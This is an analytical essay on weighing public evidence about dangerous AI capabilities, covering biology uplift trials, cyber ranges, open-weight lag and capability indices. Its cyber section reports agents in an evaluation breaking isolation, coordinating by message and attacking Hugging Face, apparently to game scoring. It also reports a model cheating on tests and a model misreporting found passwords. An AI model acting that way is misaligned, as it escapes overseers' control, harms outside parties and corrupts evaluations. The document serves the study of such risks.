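Outsiders can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission. They can download it, choose their own harness and budget, and remove its refusal training. They can also run the same version again years later, because the developer can't withdraw the copies they already have. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes one such test of GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model turned public security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

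Tests of open models show what is already available to anyone with suitable hardware, and can help predict how soon a capability will spread. In cyber capabilities, GLM-5.3 was 6–7 months behind the best closed models in October 2026. Across all subjects, the gap between open and closed models was about three months in October 2025 and four months in the first part of 2026. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models, open or closed, had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14.

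If undisclosed models are two months ahead of public ones, and open-weight models are four months behind, a new capability takes about six months to get from a company's staff to anyone who can download a model. For cyber attacks, the total is eight or nine months. Defenders can use this as a rough planning figure, but both gaps can change, and the two-month figure is weakly sourced and isn't specific to cybersecurity.

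Open-weight models are a less reliable guide to closed companies' methods. Buck notes that developers probably trained many of them partly on closed models' answers, so the gap in scores may understate how far behind the open-weight developers' own techniques are. If the leading companies stopped selling their best models, open-weight developers would also lose some of this training data. Open models might then fall further behind just when outsiders needed them more to estimate what the leading companies could do.

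## Do published results show how much a model would help an attacker?

Published results only partly show how much a model would help an attacker. Tests show that the best models have much of the knowledge an attacker would need and can do some of the work, but few tests measure how much more an attacker could do with a model than without one. In biology, the largest laboratory trial found no clear benefit for novices, but it used models from mid-2025. The evidence is stronger in cybersecurity, where models have broken into simulated and real networks.

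### From exam questions to real attacks

The evidence forms a rough ladder, from tests of what a model knows to records of what attackers have done with one.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves unproved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge test | The model answers expert questions correctly | That a user could ask the right questions and apply the answers |
| Task test | The model completes one piece of work, such as writing a laboratory protocol | That this piece of work was what stopped attackers before |
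| Simulated threat | The model, or a person using it, gets through many steps of an imitation attack | That the attack would work against real defences, or with materials a real attacker could get |
| Controlled uplift trial | People do better with the model than a similar group does without it | That other people would gain as much, or that a newer model would help no more |
| Observed misuse | Someone used a model in a real attack | That the attack would have failed without the model, or that undetected attacks are similar |

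Developers usually start with knowledge tests, which are quick and cheap. According to the Frontier Model Forum, if experts believe that novices can't carry out an attack without a certain skill, and the model can't supply that skill, the developer can conclude that the risk is low without simulating the rest of the attack. This only works if the experts have picked the right skill. Once a model can supply that skill, the developer needs a simulation or a trial to find out how much that would help an attacker.

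Evidence further down the table isn't always better. For example, a controlled trial in which people write plans on paper may reveal less about laboratory work than a task test that ends with a real experiment.

### High scores on biology tests

For the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI tested models' knowledge with more than 280 open-ended biology questions and compared them with people who had relevant doctorates or equivalent experience. The experts scored 38%. Models overtook them in early 2024, and by late 2025 the best score was about 60% higher than theirs, or roughly 61%. The best models were also up to 90% better than experts at advising on laboratory experiments that had gone wrong.

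Models also did well on some task-based tests. They began to write feasible protocols in late 2024, and AISI confirmed in a laboratory that selected protocols worked. They still struggled to finish a longer genetic design task because, although they could find the right information, they often failed to put it together correctly.

AISI also found that non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol compared with non-experts who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The difference in success rates can be much smaller than this ratio suggests. For example, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, their odds would have been 0.25. The model group's odds would then have been 4.7 times that, or 1.175, which is a success rate of 54%, or 2.7 times the internet group's rate.

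Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a similarly large effect on eight sets of computer-based tasks. Their 57 participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) and beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert score. Models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were sometimes making the answers worse. Almost 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

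None of these people had to grow a cell or handle a pipette.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether the benefit carries over to physical work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to leading models and the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that imitate steps in making a virus. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

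Four people with models (5.2%) and five with only the internet (6.6%) completed the three tasks in the core sequence. The ratio between the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. If the long-run success rate with the internet alone is 6.6%, the rate with a model could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6% to 17%.

Model users did somewhat better on most individual tasks. For example, 68.8% of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The difference was significant among participants who attended nearly every session, but that was one of several comparisons the researchers made. Model users also got further before failing. They had a higher completion rate than the internet group on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

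After seeing how few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to an AI model makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% chance that the effect is positive. Because they chose this analysis after seeing those completion numbers, it deserves less weight than the comparison they registered in advance.

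Most experts expected a larger effect. Before the results came out, biologists and people with good forecasting records predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would complete the core sequence. Both forecasts were too high, which suggests the work was harder than they had thought, with or without AI.

### Why the result doesn't settle the matter for newer models

The trial's results are imprecise even for the models it tested. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but the actual rates were much lower. They calculate that, at those rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

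The models tested are also old. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, according to a post by one of its senior authors, Luca Righetti, for METR (2026). At the recent rate of 14 ECI points a year, the frontier has risen by about 20 points since the trial began in June 2025. But a higher score on general benchmarks doesn't necessarily make a model more useful in the laboratory. When the trial began, models could already beat most virologists on written troubleshooting questions, yet participants who used models still did no better on the core sequence.

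How much a better model would help depends partly on why people failed. On one of the core tasks, the models often recommended the wrong genetic sequences and materials. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, so success on that task could rise quickly. Other failures had more to do with the users. Forty percent of the model group never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine, and people who used the models more didn't do better at growing cells. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a manual technique by watching someone. A more knowledgeable chatbot might not help much with manual techniques, but one that could watch the user work might help a lot.

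Righetti thinks trials like this one may underestimate what happens in practice, since people take time to learn how to use a model and outside developers take months to build tools around it. A real attacker might also spend much longer than eight weeks. Other differences could lead to an overestimate, since the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to buy materials, avoid attention or join the tasks into one continuous process. Nobody has measured how large these effects are.

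We can't tell whether a model from late 2026 is dangerous from a null result in mid-2025 or from the newer model's higher benchmark scores. We would learn more by repeating the trial than by arguing over the old result. The first trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million Righetti gives for LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark. He proposes running such trials about twice a year.

Even a precise estimate of uplift wouldn't directly measure risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high. They presumably expected other obstacles to remain, such as finding someone who wants to cause an outbreak.

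### How RAND reached two different conclusions

RAND, an American research organisation, has published one paper that found AI gave no measurable help in planning a biological attack and another that calls models capable of guiding an attacker. The models in the second paper are about a year newer, but the papers differ more in what the researchers counted as evidence.

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) compared teams that planned an attack using only the internet with teams that also had a language model from the summer of 2023. Experts judged how viable the plans were and found no statistically significant difference. With only 15 teams, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and Walsh (2024) warned at the time against treating this result, or a similar early one, as conclusive. The study also didn't measure how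 far the models were from the ability a workable plan would require.

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) questioned three 2024 models, Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They judged the models' instructions for a virology procedure accurate and concluded that models can already guide motivated users towards a biological weapon. The study had no comparison group, and no novice tried to follow the instructions.

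Both sets of observations could be correct. A model can give accurate instructions that help very little, because the user could have found them online or can't carry them out. Brent and McKelvey respond to the second possibility by arguing that experts overrate *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that people normally learn from a teacher. They point to a past attacker who managed difficult chemistry, and say that words can convey most of what such a person needs.

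The laboratory trial provides some evidence for each side. More than half of the internet group managed to grow cells without a teacher or an AI model, which supports Brent and McKelvey because this task was supposed to depend heavily on tacit knowledge. But around 94% of all participants failed to complete the core sequence, including 73 of the 77 who could ask a model for instructions at any time. Brent and McKelvey's dialogues are good evidence that the information is available, but dialogues can't establish their conclusion about motivated users.

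### Trials with newer models

Human trials used to be rare in developers' reports. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only one of seven developers, Anthropic, with running one. In that trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan. More trials have appeared since, but they also seem to have tested only written plans.

The largest published study of this question comes from Amazon. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had 527 non-experts write attack plans involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, using either an unreleased model or an ordinary search engine. Experts graded the plans without knowing which tool each person had used. The researchers found what they call "material uplift" only for radiological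 weapons. Amazon then added safeguards in that area and reported that the model no longer exceeded the threshold.

The biology result is less reassuring than it sounds, because the threshold was strict. A gain had to be statistically significant, equal at least 10% of the grading scale, and appear both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they improved an existing one. A gain of 8 points on a 100-point scale wouldn't count, even if it were statistically significant. Amazon also doesn't name the model, so outsiders can't tell how close it was to the frontier.

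Anthropic included two biology uplift trials in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. *Section 2*, an online summary of the card, says that participants' virology protocols averaged 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. If those second-hand figures are right, the protocols were better with the newer model but still had several serious faults. The participants were trained biologists, so the result doesn't show what a novice could do.

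In November 2026, the AI company Reflection made a different comparison, described in its *Beam Model Technical Report*. A small trial tested whether novices planned better with its new model, Beam, than with Kimi K3, an open-weight model that was already available. The result wasn't statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. This kind of comparison can help a company decide whether releasing another model would add to the danger. It can't show how much either model helps, because the difference would be zero even if both made novices three times as likely to succeed.

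Researchers don't agree on what "uplift" means. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), OpenAI has used the word for improvement from one model version to the next, while RAND uses it for any gain in human performance. The paper advises treating each trial as evidence about one combination of model, users and task. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against comparing figures from written tests with figures from laboratories. The 4.7, 4.16 and 1.42 reported above are therefore not estimates of the same quantity, and averaging them would be meaningless.

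The same review explains why the choice of participants matters. A lone novice mostly gains information from a model but still lacks the skill to use it. An organised group can divide the work among people who have that skill. A state programme may gain proportionally less because it is already highly capable, but a small improvement there could matter more than a large one for a novice.

No one appears to have published a trial yet in which novices used 2026 models in a laboratory. Reflection says it is in the early stages of such trials for more capable models. AISI has studied how AI affects people's laboratory work and says it aims to publish more of the results. Until these groups publish, the best evidence on hands-on uplift will remain more than a year old, a longer lag than in most academic research on AI.

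### What the cyber ranges show

A cyber attack takes place mostly on computers, so a simulation can include many more of its steps than a biology test can. Models improved quickly on these simulations. In early 2024, they completed just over 10% of AISI's apprentice-level cyber tasks. By late 2025, they completed half, and one model had completed a task that normally requires more than ten years' experience.

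In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete The Last Ones, the simulated company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 soon became the second, also in a minority of its attempts. These are too few attempts to rank the two models, since 3 successes in 10 are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

The Last Ones range has no staff watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms. On a defended network, one careless step can end the attack. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps and each has a 5% chance of alerting someone who can stop it. The attacker would complete all 32 unnoticed about 19% of the time (0.95³²). A model that completed the undefended range in 30% of attempts would then succeed in only about 6%.

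A 6% success rate is still a serious threat if the attacker doesn't care who the victim is. A criminal group that tried to break into 50 similar companies, with an independent 6% chance each time, would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The same model would be much less useful to a state that wanted one particular company's secrets. Readers can't distinguish between these cases using the range results alone.

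Evaluations without a human comparison group don't measure uplift, which is how much a model improves what a person can do. An expert who could already attack a network in 20 hours would mainly save time, while a novice might gain an ability they never had. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* compared people working with and without AI. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technically trained participants 1.4 times as fast, but neither difference was statistically significant.

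Those figures leave out everyone who failed. If AI helped some weaker novices finish instead of giving up, they were probably slow, and their times would make the AI look less helpful than it was. Refusals also held people back. Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-ups. Unlike AISI's ranges, the trial therefore measured a model together with its safeguards.

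### Two real attacks

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, while people chose the targets and made a few important decisions in each attack.

If human labour fell by that much, the same team could run five to ten times as many attacks. But Anthropic's percentage doesn't show how long people would have needed for the same work, or how much of the AI's work was useful. Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that didn't work. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic hadn't published the technical traces that would let others check its account.

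The second attack took place in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No malicious user was involved. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked.

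This is strong evidence that AI agents can break into a real organisation that hasn't agreed to a test, but weaker evidence of how much they would help an attacker. An ordinary criminal would have to pay for the agents and get around the safeguards on the public product, and might use them for something they were worse at.

### Had public evaluations pointed to these attacks?

Results published before the espionage campaign had shown the capabilities it relied on more clearly than what attackers could achieve with them. AISI's data show that by mid-2025 models could complete cyber tasks of a little over an hour without help. The attackers could use a model in a much longer operation by dividing the work into short tasks and stepping in when a decision was needed. A test of what a model does alone can therefore underestimate how much it helps a skilled team.

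AISI's report also came out in December 2025, after Anthropic had disclosed the campaign. The most direct public warning was probably another Anthropic incident report, from August 2025, about a criminal who had used Claude in an extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations. The NCSC's May 2025 assessment also holds up fairly well, since the agency expected attackers to use AI widely and skilled people to remain involved.

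The warnings before the Hugging Face attack were clearer. AISI had shown in April that a model could attack a whole simulated network, and METR had reported in June how often GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in its tests. A reader of both reports could have predicted that a capable model might attack the systems around an evaluation to score better. Neither report covered hundreds of agents working together, and few readers could have predicted the victim or the month.

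Warnings are easy to find after an event has happened, so a fair test of public evaluations would also count the warnings that were not followed by an event. Nobody seems to have kept a list of those warnings.

### What incident reports miss

Developers can see what customers do on their own services, so their reports mostly describe misuse they detected there. An attacker who downloads an open-weight model leaves no record with its developer. Suppose attackers run 100 AI-assisted campaigns in a year, 60 on monitored services and 40 with downloaded models. If developers detect half of the first group and victims trace 5% of the second to AI, the public might hear of 30 cases from the first group and 2 from the second. Monitored services would then account for about 94% of known cases but only 60% of all campaigns.

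The attackers who get caught may not be typical. Careless groups and heavy users are probably easier to detect than someone who asks a few harmless-looking questions. Developers then choose which detected cases to publish, and they have more reason to publish a dramatic case that they stopped than a dull one that they failed to stop. A rise in published cases could mean that misuse has increased, that detection has improved or that companies have become more willing to disclose cases.

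Even a developer's own monitoring can fail. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on 16 July, three days after it ended, but OpenAI didn't find that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July. If the victim had noticed nothing, the public might have learned of the attack much later. Journalists sometimes find what monitoring misses. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) mentions a New York Times investigation that found Boko Haram militants in Nigeria were using AI, mostly closed models, to plan attacks.

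Published incidents are good evidence that a kind of misuse is possible, but not of how common it is. They also rarely show what the attacker would have achieved without AI. Boko Haram planned attacks for years before chatbots existed, so we can't tell from its members' current use of chatbots how many attacks, if any, the chatbots made possible.

### Open-weight models in cyber attacks

Semafor reports AISI's estimate that the most capable open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's figure of 6–7 months for GLM-5.3 is at the upper end of that range. If the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026, a four-to-seven-month lag means the best open-weight models can complete tasks 36% to 55% as long as the best closed models can.

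The lag between frontier and open-weight models gives defenders a rough date to plan for. Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in April 2026, so open-weight models might do so between August and November. That date is uncertain because the lag describes cyber capabilities in general, and open-weight developers may take longer to match long attacks than short tasks. An attacker would also need suitable hardware, which can be rented, and a good harness, which can be downloaded.

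Anthropic detected the espionage campaign in September 2025. If the lag was similar at that time, then sometime between January and April 2026 open-weight models caught up with the Claude model the attackers used. From then on, a group with enough technical skill could have attempted a similar campaign with a model running on its own computers, where no AI company would have been able to detect or report it.

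## How can incomplete reports be combined into one judgement?

Researchers can combine benchmark scores statistically, even when the models were tested on different benchmarks, and expert panels can weigh evidence that doesn't come as scores. Neither method can supply unpublished results, so an analyst also has to decide how much to infer from their absence.

### Pooling scores in the Epoch Capabilities Index

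The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) places 264 AI models on a single scale. Researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind described the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Google DeepMind, whose models are on the scale, paid for the work. The method is close to item response theory, which education researchers developed to compare students who took different exams.

Each AI model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. Together they give the score that the model should get:

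expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The expected score rises with capability along an S-shaped curve that is almost flat near 0% and 100%. A benchmark therefore can't distinguish between two models that are both far below its difficulty or both far above it.

The slope sets how steep the middle of the curve is. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, with the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but the slope is 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

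Nobody sets these numbers by hand. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit all the known scores.

This links models that never took the same test. In an invented example, model A took only test X, model B took only test Y, and a third model, L, took both. Both tests have a slope of 0.1 to keep the sums simple.

| Model | Test X | Test Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
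| A | 82% | Not tested |
| B | Not tested | 50% |
| L | 73% | 27% |

Rearranging the formula gives C − D = ln(score / (1 − score)) / α. For L on test X, that is ln(0.73 / 0.27) / 0.1, or about 10, so L is 10 points above the difficulty of X. The same calculation puts L 10 points below the difficulty of Y, so Y is 20 points harder than X. Model A's 82% puts it 15 points above X. Model B's 50% puts it level with Y, which is 20 points above X. B is therefore 5 points more capable than A, although its score was 32 percentage points lower.

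Someone could also check the result by running A on test Y, where it should score about 38%, and B on test X, where it should score about 88%.

If the slopes are unknown too, the calculation needs at least two linking models of different ability, though in practice there are many more. The original paper used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the 6,802 scores in a complete table. The researchers left out random sets of benchmarks 100 times to see how much the results depended on which benchmarks were included. The estimated rate of progress was 0.55 units a year on the paper's own scale, and 95% of the repeat estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64.

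A single number hides some differences. In the same paper, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) rebuilt the ECI with four separate abilities. It found that models had passed every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning, but that human experts still led on "fluid intelligence".

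The index also can't rank models whose scores are close. In Epoch AI's figures from about the start of September 2026, Claude Fable 5 had 162.5 points (90% interval 159.3 to 165.8) and GPT-5.6 Sol had 161.1 (158.7 to 164.4), so either could be the better model.

### What pooling can't repair

Contamination in one model can distort the comparison between two uncontaminated models. Suppose L had seen some of the answers to test X and would have scored 62% without them, instead of 73%. Then L is only 5 points above X, Y is only 15 points harder than X, and A and B are equally capable, so L's inflated score accounted for the whole gap between them.

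One inflated score among hundreds of models does little damage, but contamination shared by many models can do more. If most recent models have seen the answers to the same public benchmarks, they will all look further ahead of older models than they are. The margins of error won't widen to reflect this, because the inflated scores agree with each other.

Pooling also goes wrong when scores are missing for a reason. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 53% on Humanity's Last Exam, but with "refusal and fallback in 9% of tasks". In a fallback, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers the question instead. Fable 5's own score could be as low as 44%, if Opus 4.8 got all of those questions right and Fable 5 would have got them all wrong, or as high as 62%, if the reverse were true. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* explains that evaluators who used the model through Anthropic's programming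 interface could either allow the fallback or count a refusal as a failure, so their scores may not be comparable. Outsiders had no scores of their own for Claude Mythos 5, because Anthropic hadn't released it publicly.

Epoch AI can reduce the effect of developers' selective reporting, but only for models that outsiders can test. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, it runs 13 of the index's 59 benchmarks itself and takes another 32 from outside leaderboards. The other 14 rely on developers' scores, and most of those are old tests such as MMLU. When a model has several scores on one benchmark, for example at different levels of reasoning effort, Epoch AI uses the highest. This suits a question about what the model can do, but choosing the best of several results can slightly exaggerate the model's ability.

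No formula can measure an ability that nobody has tested. The general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a separate Cyber ECI with 34 more such benchmarks. Because Epoch AI scales the Cyber ECI to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, it can show a sudden jump by one model, but not whether hacking ability is improving faster than other abilities. There is no comparable pool of results for hands-on laboratory work with 2026 models.

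### How the International AI Safety Report weighs evidence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers many questions that benchmarks don't, such as how criminals use AI and how it affects jobs. Bengio and colleagues drew on scientific, technical and socioeconomic evidence published before December 2025, including work by AI companies. For risks that depend on future capabilities, they also used modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theoretical analysis, and warned readers that this evidence is weaker.

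Outside specialists reviewed early drafts. A combined draft then went to the international advisory panel, a group of senior researchers, and representatives of civil society and industry, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The writers incorporated comments "where appropriate" and kept full control of the text, so a company could object to a finding but couldn't veto it. The report makes no policy recommendations and, according to its disclaimer, doesn't necessarily represent the views of any contributor or government.

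Where specialists broadly agree, the report states the shared view, such as which tasks "most experts agree" AI can or can't perform. Where they disagree, it usually describes the competing positions instead of averaging them. On progress up to 2030, it presents four OECD scenarios, ranging from stagnation to acceleration, and finds little consensus on which is most likely. Averaging those views might have suggested moderate progress, which few of the experts may expect. The drawback is that a hospital or ministry still has to choose its own probabilities.

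Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" in which AI systems often do well in tests but worse in real work. In one study they cite, experienced programmers believed that AI was speeding them up when it was making them 19% slower on complex tasks. They also say that testers can rarely prove a model can't do something dangerous, because its performance depends so much on the prompt and the examples. Outsiders, they add, know especially little about the systems companies use internally.

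The most obvious weakness of such a report is its age. The report published in February 2026 stated that the best systems had a 50% success rate on software tasks of just over two hours. By June, the lowest of METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, roughly five times as long. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl concede in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that one report a year is too slow, and they began publishing shorter Key Updates after the first edition. A careful reader would use the full report to understand how the evidence fits together, but would look up recent figures elsewhere.

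### The arithmetic of silence

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a model has some dangerous capability, and nobody has published an alarming report about it. How much the absence of such a report should change the analyst's estimate depends on how likely that absence would be if the model had the capability and how likely it would be if the model didn't. The numbers in this example are invented.

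In a hypothetical group of 200 models, 100 have the capability, so the starting probability that any one model has it is 50%. If outsiders do little testing, no alarming report appears for 60 of the models with the capability and 95 of those without it. The reports on the other five models without it are false alarms.

| Public testing | Silent cases with the capability | Silent cases without it | Probability of the capability, given silence |
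| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Little | 60 | 95 | 60/155, or 39% |
| Thorough | 10 | 95 | 10/105, or about 10% |

With little testing, the absence of an alarming report lowers the probability that a model has the capability only from 50% to 39%. With a thorough public testing programme, it lowers the probability to about 10%. An alarming report would be much stronger evidence than the absence of one when there has been little testing. It would appear for 40 models with the capability and five without it, which raises the probability to 89%.

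The analyst can estimate the chance that a capability goes unreported from the chances of three steps: someone runs a suitable test, the test reveals the capability, and someone publishes the result. If these chances are 80%, 70% and 70%, a report appears in about 39% of cases and the capability goes unreported in the other 61%. To reduce the 61% to 10%, all three chances would have to be about 97%. A government that pays for excellent tests but lets developers decide whether to publish the results will therefore learn little when no report appears.

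When several evaluators have published nothing, their silence may count as only one piece of evidence. For example, if five evaluators are silent because the developer gave none of them access, the silence of the other four adds no information to that of the first. Silence in the week after a release is also weaker evidence than silence a year later.

Silence can also be evidence that a capability exists, as it was when Flyorov noticed that papers on fission had disappeared. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a company has made a breakthrough in some technique. A company with a breakthrough would stop publishing on the technique 80% of the time, and one without would stop 20% of the time for other reasons. If the company does stop, the probability of a breakthrough rises to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%, which is still less likely than not.

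### A worked judgement: Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

In spring 2026, Anthropic claimed that Claude Mythos Preview was a leap in hacking ability, while sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar scores on several benchmarks. On 11 June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gathered the public evidence.

"Leap in hacking ability" is too vague to judge because finding a flaw in software is a different skill from developing an *exploit*, a way to make the flaw do something useful to an attacker. A narrower question is whether, on the evidence public by 11 June, the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave its partners in April was better than GPT-5.5 at turning known flaws into working exploits.

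| Report | What it covers | How to use it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's announcement | The company's claim of a leap | As the claim to test |
| Early comparisons with GPT-5.5 | In some cases, an earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview | Set aside those that tested the wrong version |
| Epoch AI's Cyber ECI | About 15 benchmarks, mostly of exploit development | Main evidence |
| ExploitBench and ExploitGym | Exploits for known flaws in real software | Already counted in the Cyber ECI |
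| AISI's Cooling Tower range | An attack on a simulated network | Extra evidence, since Epoch AI couldn't include the April version's result |
| Flaws disclosed by 21 organisations | Finding flaws | Answers a different question |
| Reports from the maintainers of curl | Finding flaws | Answers a different question |

The early checkpoint explains part of the disagreement. Epoch AI found that it was about as good as GPT-5.5, while the April version was much stronger. Some sceptics had described the early checkpoint correctly, but Anthropic's partners were using a different version.

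The surge in disclosed flaws doesn't belong in this judgement, because more searching could explain much of it even if the model were no better than its predecessors. Anthropic was offering its partners up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws. The results from curl, a widely used and heavily checked code library, support this explanation. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw there and raised four false alarms, after curl's maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners.

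That leaves the Cyber ECI and Cooling Tower. On the Cyber ECI, Epoch AI estimated that the April version of Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months) and that GPT-5.5 was 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). GPT-5.5 came out about half a month later, when the trend was slightly higher, so Mythos Preview led it by about 7 − 3 − 0.5 = 3.5 months of progress.

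If the errors in the two estimates are independent and roughly normal on each side of the central figure, the 90% interval for the lead runs from about one month behind to ten months ahead. The probability that Mythos Preview was ahead is then about 90%. Both estimates use the same trend line, so some of their errors probably cancel out, which would make that probability slightly too low.

According to Epoch AI, the April version of Mythos Preview completed AISI's Cooling Tower range in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed it before, and every other model failed all 10 attempts. If Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equally good and had three successes between them in 20 attempts, there would be about an 11% chance that all three were Mythos Preview's. This is modest evidence, and attacking a network also takes skills other than exploit development. If we treat the result as twice as likely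 if Mythos Preview is better than if it is not, the probability that it is better rises from 90% to about 95%.

Several biases could have exaggerated the lead. Many of the benchmarks use flaws that were already public, so Mythos Preview may have seen some of the solutions in training, although GPT-5.5 may have too. Anthropic itself ran the test on 405 financial programs on the Ethereum blockchain, and reported that Mythos Preview exploited every one it was tested on. The developers and evaluators used different harnesses and numbers of attempts. This analysis also focuses on Mythos Preview because it stood out, and the model that stands out most has usually had some luck.

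Other biases could have made the lead look smaller than it was. Mythos Preview scored close to the maximum on two of the benchmarks, Cybench and CyberGym. Epoch AI also left out Anthropic's newest exploit results, partly because nobody knew the highest achievable score.

ExploitGym estimates that only 60–70% of its 898 flaws could be exploited in the way the test required, so Epoch AI treated 65% as the maximum score. Epoch AI found that any maximum of 50% or more gave similar results, so uncertainty about the number of faulty tasks had little effect.

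The biases that could have exaggerated the lead seem somewhat more serious, mainly because of the public flaws and the different test conditions. That is a reason to go back down from 95% to around 90%, with a range wide enough to allow for errors in the method itself. The analyst could write:

The April version of Claude Mythos Preview was very likely (80–95%) better than GPT-5.5 at turning known software flaws into working exploits. The best estimate of its lead is three to four months of progress, but it may have been anywhere from almost zero to ten months. Confidence in this judgement is moderate because results from several benchmarks are consistent, but few testers ran both models under identical conditions.

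This judgement is more cautious than Epoch AI's conclusion that Mythos Preview was "much better than GPT-5.5". Epoch AI's intervals support "better" more strongly than "much better".

The most useful new evidence would be a test of both models on the same private set of recent flaws, with equal budgets and harnesses that suit each model. If GPT-5.5 came within a few points of Mythos Preview, the probability should fall to near 50%. If Mythos Preview exploited twice as many flaws, the probability should rise above 95%, and "much better" would be justified. Evidence that Mythos Preview had trained on solutions to the benchmarks' flaws would lower the probability, depending on how many it had seen. More reports of newly discovered flaws should barely change the probability, however large the numbers, unless they also show how well each model could exploit those flaws.

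## Should decisions rest mainly on public evidence?

Public evidence is enough for most decisions about general preparedness and for tracking how fast AI is improving. It is rarely enough to approve the release of a particular new model, and it can't rule out a severe capability. People who argue about whether public evidence is enough often have different decisions in mind, but they also disagree about what to do while evidence is missing.

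### The case for letting public evidence lead

Anyone can check a public result, including people whom neither the developer nor the government would have chosen. Suppose a published test contains a hidden fault and 50 outside groups examine it. If each has an independent 5% chance of noticing the fault, there is a 92% chance that at least one will. Two expert reviewers working in secret, with a 20% chance each, would have only a 36% chance of finding it. The advantage is smaller in practice because real groups make similar mistakes and most of them never look, but outsiders did find the contradicted answers in Humanity's Last Exam.

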